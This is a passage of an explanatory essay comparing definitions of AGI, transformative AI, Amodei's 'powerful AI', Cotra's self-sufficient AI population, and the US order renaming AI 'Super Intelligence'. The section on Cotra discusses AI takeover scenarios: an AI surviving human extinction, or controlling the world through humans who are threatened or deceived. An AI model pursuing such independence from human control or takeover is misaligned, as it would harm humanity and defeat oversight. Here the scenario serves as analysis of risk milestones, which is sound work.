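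François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defines AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find easy but that are unfamiliar, so memorising past answers helps little. In the third version, the system has to explore a new environment and work out the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. So even people who agree on a definition and a test can disagree about the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

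The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Different abilities can interfere with each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

### Toner's argument

In 2026 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued that it was time to move on from the term. Her argument has four steps:

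1. "AGI" is a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings, not a single point.
2. AI's abilities are so uneven that a system may satisfy some of these meanings long before others.
3. The best current systems do satisfy some but not others, so they are inside the cloud.
4. The word therefore gives different listeners different ideas, and now misleads more than it helps.

An obvious reply is that people shouldn't give up a useful distinction just because advertisers have blurred it, and one of Toner's readers made a version of this argument. The reader remembered "AGI" having a fairly standard meaning a decade earlier, when it meant a system at least as good as the average person at everything people do. The reader thought "motivated bad actors" had since stretched the term so that they could claim success.

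The reply doesn't address the term's range of meanings well, because that range is older than the advertising. Toner lists a definition by Pennachin and Goertzel, who edited the book that revived the term. They describe an AGI that solves problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". This differs greatly from both the reader's standard meaning and OpenAI's. Toner doesn't think fuzziness is a fault in itself, since "love" and "justice" are fuzzy too.

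The second step doesn't depend on advertising either, because the systems themselves are uneven in ability. If AI had progressed from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, the economist Basil Halperin spent three hours "babysitting" GPT-5.6, one of the best models of summer 2026, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, as he told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Astra came out a few days before that interview appeared, and controlling a computer was one of its main improvements. The weak spots change, and they may also shrink. If they shrink quickly, the definitions could apply to the same systems again within a few years, and the problem Toner describes would be temporary.

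The reply is strongest against the third step. An essay that Willison quoted in January 2026 argues that the key word in the name is "general", and that "generality has been achieved". Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, each had one purpose, whereas language models acquired a vast range of uses from a single kind of training. On this view, current systems are AGI rather than in a cloud, and the word still marks the contrast it was introduced to mark.

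Toner agrees that the original ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022. But a word that covers everything from that chatbot to Astra conveys very little in 2026, and most people who hear "AGI" expect something at the human level or beyond. People can also distinguish narrow from general AI without the word, since they already speak of "general-purpose" AI, a term Toner mocks as "obviously a totally different thing".

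It is sometimes worth restoring a precise meaning to a vague term. Food sellers used "organic" loosely until governments set legal standards for it, which made the label more informative. But nobody is in a position to set such a standard for "AGI", and commercial interests don't explain all of the disagreement over the term, since Chollet and the psychometric authors disagree about what intelligence is.

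Toner's evidence that the word misleads people is weaker. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing, but one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain, including being conscious. The example is plausible, but she doesn't show how often this happens. She does show that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Part of that disagreement is probably about the facts rather than the word's meaning. Toner recommends naming specific milestones instead, but would keep "AGI-pilled" because she thinks its vagueness is useful.

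### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

If people disagree about AGI because they value different things, more test results won't settle the matter. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts of this kind "essentially contested" in a 1956 lecture. His examples included art, democracy and social justice, and he gave seven conditions for applying the term.

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
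|---|---|
| The concept credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly. Calling a system AGI is a compliment to its builders, even from people who fear it |
| The achievement is complex, and people value it as a whole | Yes. It combines memory, reasoning, learning and breadth |
| People can reasonably differ about how much each part contributes | Yes. Chollet gives most weight to learning, and OpenAI's Charter to work |
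| The concept is open to revision in circumstances that nobody can predict | Yes. Chollet and his colleagues have replaced their test twice as AI improved |
| Each side knows that others use different criteria, and defends its own use against theirs | Sometimes |
| The concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority all sides accept | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Doubtful |

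Specialists know they are competing over the word, but Toner's three imaginary people think they agree, so they aren't contesting anything in Gallie's sense. The public argument about AGI may therefore meet fewer of Gallie's conditions than the academic one.

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from words that people merely use confusedly. People who disagree about democracy can all claim to be heirs of the same revolutions. AGI had no artificial example to start from when the term was coined. The human mind is the natural candidate for an exemplar, since nearly every definition mentions humans, but it isn't artificial. The definitions also pick different humans, such as the average worker or the well-educated adult. Gopnik would say that none of these humans has general intelligence.

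Competition between definitions has improved the tests, since psychometric work drew attention to memory and Chollet drew attention to unfamiliar problems. But without an agreed exemplar, it is hard to say what else the competition would be improving. "AGI" fits the first four of Gallie's conditions well and the rest poorly, so by his standard it may be partly a contested concept and partly just a confusing word.

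*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reaches a similar view. It finds that "intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie described, but leaves open whether the parties to the dispute share an exemplar. Its argument needs only the weaker claim that the dispute won't end just because AI becomes more capable.

### One claim and several verdicts

Aguilera Briones's paper also introduces DAF-AGI, a framework for judging whether a definition of AGI could serve as a public standard. A user rates a definition low, partial or high on five points:

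- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the outcome
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it states clearly if autonomy matters
- whether it specifies who or what the system must match
- whether its meaning stays stable over time

Separately, the user records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rules. There is no overall score, because a good total could hide the fact that whoever wrote the definition also certifies success.

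Aguilera Briones illustrated the framework by testing a claim drawn from the debates of 2023 to 2025 that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim held depended on which family of definitions was applied.

| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Can be true, if people accept the choice of tasks |
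| Economic | Human work that AI can replace | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | Position on DeepMind's grid | Not established, since the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Match with an adult's whole mental profile | Not established, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | Success at unfamiliar puzzles | Not established, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% |
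| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects a single definition | None |

The claim sounds convincing partly because it mentions a well-educated adult. The psychometric definition requires matching that adult's whole profile, weak spots included, while the claim requires only outperforming the adult on many tasks, which whoever makes the claim can choose. A pocket calculator would meet that standard if the tasks were all arithmetic. Aguilera Briones therefore rated the performance family low on four of the five points. The psychometric and learning families did best, with three high ratings each.

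A defender of the claim can reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding, and that a system that does most of what educated adults are paid to do shouldn't fail because its memory works differently. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and that people should make it openly.

The main limitation is that one person, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the claim and gave the ratings. A second grouping of the definitions shows the same mismatch, but Aguilera Briones concedes that this is not an independent test, because the same person designed both groupings. Nobody has yet checked whether other people using the framework would reach the same ratings.

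The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. Astra scored 62.7% on a newer test than the one behind the 24%, so the figures aren't comparable, but it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the newer test's levels. Someone applying the framework to Astra could easily reach a different verdict in that row. The finding that the rows need not agree is more durable because it doesn't depend much on the ratings.

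### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal, and not only as a word. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who share the word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that could support almost any conclusion.
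- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals the field adopts.
- The promise of a general system lets researchers put off deciding what it is for.
- The debate excludes some communities and disciplines.

They recommend more specific goals, a variety of approaches, and the inclusion of more people in choosing both.

The fifth trap, "generality debt", is the most closely tied to the word. The paper counts eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and its performance on material it never saw in training. A system can improve on one of these and not on another. Yet the paper notes, citing earlier work, that most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it.

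Several of the other traps would exist without AGI. Researchers chase high benchmark scores because they bring attention and jobs, and would do the same if the field's official goal were better translation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes these habits worse, which is plausible but hard to measure. They also suggest that if the field does need a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though unobjectionable to most people, and companies already claim to be pursuing it. They argue more convincingly for having many specific goals.

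### The contract clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) collected the later versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

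The Charter's definition was too loose for a contract on this scale. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could come close to applying this definition, but it has little to do with intelligence. A very profitable system of modest ability would meet it, and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would have to be judged by the profits it could have earned.

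The clause also meant that OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified one or 2030 ended, whichever came first. In February 2026 they announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged.

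Two months later they changed the agreement again. Under the terms of 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. The companies have not explained why they dropped the clause or, as Aguilera Briones points out, what happened to the panel.

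### The companies' retreat and return

Companies had begun to avoid the word before the clause disappeared. In the summer of 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", though OpenAI's mission was to build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had long disliked the term and preferred "powerful AI". His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking", as Gizmodo reported. Microsoft had an interest in that view, since it stood to lose its rights if OpenAI declared AGI. By December, The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025) was describing executives "jumping ship for any other term they can find".

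The retreat from the term lasted about a year. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI was now a marketing term. Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term" while adding that it was "sort of" here. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once predicted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a sensible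 way to talk about a term with no sharp boundary, but it doesn't identify an achievement that anyone could check.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and by Roytburg's count he had already announced its arrival twice. This time he gave no definition. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang may still be right, but Nvidia's financial ties to OpenAI mean he is not an independent judge.

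Critics also had trouble with the threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had his own test, drawn up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, in which a system should complete at least eight of ten tasks. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which most well-educated adults can't do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objected that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

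OpenAI's own Charter definition would have required evidence about economically valuable work. The company has a benchmark for this, GDPval, but according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, it left the result out of the launch materials.

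## "Transformative AI" and other terms defined by effects or milestones

Long before Brockman announced the AGI era, some writers thought the field needed better terms. Karnofsky chose "transformative AI", which he defined by AI's effects on the world. Others have since tried a list of properties, the milestone of AI no longer needing people, and plain descriptions of particular events. Each author explained what was wrong with the older terms, so readers can check whether the replacement avoids the problem.

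### Karnofsky's reasons for choosing effects

In 2016 Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, should make AI a priority. It judged causes partly by how many people they affected and how deeply, so he asked how large AI's impact could be. The most significant developments he could think of were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His short definition of transformative AI therefore requires a transition on at least that scale.

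This definition let Karnofsky set aside questions he considered irrelevant to impact, such as whether a machine could have humanlike consciousness. It also covered systems that lack most human abilities. AI that read scientific papers, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do little else. He wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, partly because he saw many routes to it, some of which did not require copying most of what human brains do.

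His longer definition shows how hard it is to leave abilities out. Besides meeting the condition about jobs and wages, AI can qualify as transformative if it could do everything that human scientists would do in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition. It can also qualify by being the main driver itself, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Only this last condition is purely about effects. The jobs condition is about ability and cost, and the science condition involves both ability and effects.

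### Degrees of transformation

Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood the short definition. They had often heard that AI would bring a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. To show the scale of change it meant, the organisation charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars.

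In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) responded to the same confusion by dividing the term into degrees. They argued that every transformative change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well funded. Electricity is an example, because removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Transformative changes differ in how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are.

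| Level | What the AI could change irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society, probably with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, but so much that measures of human progress change radically or seemingly permanent trends reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

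The scheme lets people say how large a change they mean. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought that the middle level would appeal to scholars who consider the radical one centuries away or impossible. But they called the middle level simply "transformative AI", so what Karnofsky called transformative became "radically transformative". A reader who knows only one definition will misunderstand anyone who uses the other.

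The lowest level, "narrowly transformative", also has no minimum size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as another example of a choice that is now nearly impossible to reverse. A similar quirk in how people type to chatbots could fit the wording of the definition, though presumably nobody would want to count it.

Later definitions kept irreversibility but set other thresholds. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* requires "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Electricity might meet that threshold, though the definition's loose benchmarks are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Components of Strategic Clarity* also includes AI that poses a potential existential risk, so AI could count as transformative because it might cause a disaster, even if the disaster never happens.

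### How economists use the term

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) slightly changes the definition it attributes to Karnofsky. It says the transition matches the earlier revolutions but takes much less time, whereas Karnofsky set no time limit. A faster transition is a reasonable guess about AI, but requiring one would exclude a transition as slow as the Industrial Revolution.

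They doubted that any single indicator would show a sharp boundary. One marker they mentioned was output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the industrial-era average. They also pointed out that counting the share of human tasks AI can do is problematic because people stop doing the tasks that machines take over. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. Karnofsky's test avoids this problem because it always refers to the jobs of 2016.

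A year later the three economists set a numerical threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is, roughly, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If that average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%, and productivity would double in about 14 to 23 years. By comparison, output growing by 30% a year would double in less than three years. Because the threshold is a range, it is unclear whether a fourfold increase in growth is enough.

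The same economists also used the term for an ability. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They asked the speakers to assume that something like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and to work out what would follow. They called this transformative AI, although one speaker, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit its effect on innovation.

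The switch made sense because nobody can investigate whether transformative AI would greatly raise productivity growth if the term is defined as AI that does so. Economists who study a technology's effects need to describe it by something other than those effects.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine the two approaches. They define transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans" and so, "if implemented", automate all human labour. They then quote Karnofsky's definition as if it meant the same thing. Karnofsky's condition about jobs required AI to do work accounting for only half of the world's wages, and AI did not have to do that work better than people.

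Their model shows why the word "every" matters to them. Let H be the amount of human cognitive work, A the amount of AI work and S the useful result of combining them. With equal weights, one version of the model is:

S = (½Hʳ + ½Aʳ)^(1/r)

If r is negative, neither people nor AI can produce anything without the other. For example, if r is −1 and H is 1, raising A from 1 to 100 raises S only from 1 to about 1.98, and no amount of AI can raise it above 2. Without people, S is zero. If r is 1, the same 100 units of AI make S 50.5 with people and 50 without them. Growiec and colleagues treat AI as a tool when r is negative and as transformative when r is positive for all essential tasks. They use this distinction to study who earns the income, since wages lose most of their importance once human work is optional.

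Growiec and colleagues also reverse the relation between "transformative AI" and "AGI". Karnofsky thought that any AGI would probably be transformative, but that transformative AI might not be AGI. They cite evidence that current models are already AGI, but treat transformative AI as a future possibility. AISafety.info lists transformative AI among attempts to define "capability milestones", roughly the point at which AI becomes "truly intelligent", although Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid having to identify that point.

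### Three hard cases

Suppose a thousand programs each learn to do work that accounts for 0.1% of all wages. One reads X-rays and another plans freight routes. No single program would transform the economy, but together they could replace all paid work. Karnofsky's definition handles this case better than "AGI" does, because someone waiting for a single system with general abilities might miss the whole transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and that AI is a method that produces such clusters.

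But in this case it is also hard to say which AI is transformative. The economy would have changed almost as much if any one of the programs had never been built, and there was no day on which someone built transformative AI. That is a problem for a legislator who wants to license transformative systems. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for definitions. A term defined by the combined effect of many programs is useful for describing society, but it doesn't identify a particular product for regulators to inspect.

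Suppose a company builds a system that could do every job but never lets anyone use it. Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI excludes this system because no transition occurs, but his longer definition includes it because the condition about jobs depends only on what AI could do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" because nobody can be sure of a system's effects in advance. The phrase "if implemented" in Growiec and colleagues' definition also allows the unused system to qualify.

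These additions let people use the term before the effect occurs, but someone then has to judge what the system could do, which is the difficulty with "AGI". They also have to assume particular conditions for its use. A medical AI might transform a country that allowed it to treat patients and hardly affect one that banned it. Whether a system is transformative therefore depends on laws, customers and electricity as well as on the software.

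The remaining case is a transformation that people recognise only decades later. Open Philanthropy suggested that the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, although most of it was still to come. If so, the cause already existed, but people in 1810 could not have known that it deserved to be called transformative, just as nobody in 1618 could have known that the war then beginning would last thirty years.

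Economic statistics may not shorten the delay much. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, as summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, argue that gross domestic product (GDP) misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Even when a change appears in the figures, its cause may be unclear. US productivity growth has accelerated, but Syverson (2026) notes that this began when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, and that the timing fits a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. AI may be contributing now, and Syverson finds this more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. But even if AI caused all of a rise from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, growth would be about one and a half times its previous rate, well short of the threefold increase in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition.

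### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei avoided these problems by describing a system instead of its consequences. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, defines "powerful AI" as a model with these properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
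- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, such as video, a keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
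- The copies can work separately or together.

He found "AGI" imprecise and disliked the science fiction and hype attached to it. In his view, discussions of radical futures often have a tone that makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He objected just as strongly to company leaders who speak of AI like prophets leading their people to salvation.

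The plain name is less grand than "the Singularity", but Amodei summarised his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that phrase became more memorable than the name. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises the phrase as "sublime imagery". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again objected to language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Yet the essay opens with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens, and its discussion of AI autonomy is headed by a line from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Amodei may simply like these films, but citing them makes it harder to separate the subject from science fiction.

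The list is easier to check than the word "intelligence", although some items are much clearer than others. Engineers can count copies and measure speed. They will find it harder to decide whether a novel is extremely good, or whether a model that proves theorems but writes dull novels meets the first condition. The definition covers the unused system, which would count as powerful even if its owner never switched it on again. But it would exclude the thousand separate programs, although they could change the economy just as much.

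Amodei also distinguished what AI could do from the effects it would have. He asked how much would change in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. Cells take time to grow, data may be missing, and clinical trials must follow the law, so even a country of geniuses would have to wait for some results. Others did not always make this distinction. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek reported that Amodei expected "transformative AI" by 2027 or sooner, but Amodei had written that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. A reader who takes "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense would think Amodei was predicting a new industrial revolution several years earlier than he was.

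Amodei's own definition has been stable. In 2026 he repeated it with almost no changes.

### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that "AGI" now "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed a milestone that would be harder to dilute, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems that, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

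To meet this standard, an AI population would need robots that could repair the power supply, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house them. It would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran out, and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Current systems clearly can't do this. Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy. She saw that as an advantage of the standard, because it reveals a disagreement about the future that phrases like "most cognitive tasks" can hide.

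Cotra chose independence from humans as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would also destroy itself, so it would need to be self-sufficient to survive that kind of takeover. But AI might control the world while people still ran its power stations, perhaps under threat or without knowing whom they were working for. Cotra therefore warned against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, and suggested watching for steps towards self-sufficiency instead.

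The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra called this "a feature rather than a bug". She expected AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within about two years of being able to, and anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about how industry will behave. Her definition also works well for the thousand narrow programs, since a population can be self-sufficient even if no member is.

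Observers might not agree that the milestone had arrived. Nobody can run the full test, and Cotra expected a period in which robots did most of the work and it was unclear whether the few remaining humans could be replaced. People could try smaller tests, such as running a chip factory without human staff for a year, but success would not show that the factory could adapt when a mine closed or a supplier disappeared.

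### Toner's named events

Toner recommends avoiding a general term where possible. She argues that people who predict that AI will change everything at some point should name the event they think will cause the change, and explain why. She gives four examples.

| Event | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could lead to an intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as humans | It could cause massive and permanent job loss |
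| Self-sufficient AI | It could do without humans |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | It should radically change how people treat AI |

This format separates each event from its consequence, so two people can agree that a company has fully automated its research and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow. They can also give each row its own date, whereas a forecast for "AGI" or "transformative AI" requires one date for everything.

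Some of Toner's events still need definitions. "As adaptable as humans" raises the old question of which humans and which tasks, and AI could become conscious without anyone noticing, because there is no agreed test. Automated research is easier to define, though people will argue about a laboratory where one scientist still approves the experiments. To settle a similar case, the AI Futures Project asks whether a company would rather lose its human engineers or its AI.

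For those who expect the world to change beyond recognition, Toner also suggests outcomes such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year or probes leaving for other stars at nearly the speed of light. She prefers energy use to economic measures because a huge transformation may not produce startling economic figures. These outcomes would be unmistakable but would come far too late to serve as warnings. The probes also sound like science fiction, which Amodei wanted to avoid.

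### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Can observers agree when it has happened? | Does it come early enough to act on? | Does it avoid unwanted associations? | Has it stayed stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, defined by effect | Probably not for years, because they must agree on both the size of the change and its cause | No, unless "potential" effects count | Mostly, but people confuse it with ordinary business talk of transformation | No. Thresholds range from the scale of electricity to the automation of all work |
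| Powerful AI, defined by properties | Partly. Speed and copies are measurable, but genius is not | Yes, if major effects take years to follow | Partly. The name is plain, but the "country of geniuses" is not | Yes in Amodei's own essays, less so when others report his views |
| Self-sufficient AI population, defined by independence | In clear cases, but not during the ambiguous period | Too late for some kinds of takeover, though steps towards it could give warning | No. It deliberately brings human extinction to mind | Too new to judge |
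| Named events | Depends on the event, with automated research easier than consciousness | Depends on the event | Depends on the event | Too new to judge |

None of these authors tested whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way, so the answers about agreement come from examining the definitions themselves. A researcher could describe the thousand programs, the unused system and a half-automated chip industry to a group of readers and ask each one which terms apply. If readers agreed more often about self-sufficiency than about transformation, that would be stronger support for Cotra's approach than an argument about wording.

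The evidence about the terms' associations is also weak. Amodei thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take claims less seriously. This is plausible, but it is his impression, and he did not compare how readers responded to "AGI" and "powerful AI".

Stability is the only column that can be checked against past usage, and the comparison is unfair to "transformative AI". Grantmakers, governance researchers and economists have used that term for ten years, and all of them had reasons to adjust it. "Powerful AI" has been in use for only two years and is still closely tied to one author, while Cotra's and Toner's proposals date from 2026.

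## "Super Intelligence" as a government's name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", although "superintelligence" already meant something much narrower. Karnofsky and Amodei, by contrast, could only recommend their terms.

### What the word meant before the order

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far beyond people in nearly every field that matters. As he pointed out in his 2014 book, a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because its ability is too narrow. He also described three forms that superintelligence could take. The first would think as people do but much faster, so that it might read a book in seconds. The second would consist of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. The third would be better in quality, roughly as human minds are better than those of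 other animals. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would probably qualify through its speed and numbers, even if no single copy were much cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner.

DeepMind's 2023 grid defined "artificial superintelligence" slightly differently, as a general system that outperforms every human, though not necessarily by a large margin.

In 2025 companies began to use the word more loosely. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them reach their goals. He described what it would do but not how capable it had to be. In November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that his team would build "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that would always serve people, stay within limits and often specialise in one field, such as medicine. A system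 that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor but could do little else would count as superintelligence in Suleyman's usage but not under Bostrom's definition.

The older meaning remained in use alongside these. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article from 6 December, quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". At Meta, the word could therefore refer to either a helpful product for everyone or a machine that people might be unable to control.

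### What the order requires

Trump had asked on social media for alternatives to "AI". His poll also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that he signed the order a few hours after a White House lunch where nearly two dozen technology leaders discussed the risks of AI.

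The White House's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order as also saying that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies have no deadline for the switch and don't have to change anything they have already issued. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording.

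One of the order's two main reasons is that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". This is historically doubtful. The systems of 2026 can do far more than the computers of 1955, but the Dartmouth proposal already aimed at every feature of intelligence, and Good described an ultraintelligent machine ten years later.

The other reason is that today's most advanced systems "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and other fields, and no longer just imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. This is a better argument, but it applies only to those systems, and the order's definition covers far more.

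In the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so the order changes the name without changing which systems are included. The statute, as given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The statute also says that these systems perceive their environments, automatically turn what they perceive into models, and use the models to work out options. A spam filter that learns from examples fits this description reasonably well.

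### The request for a new definition

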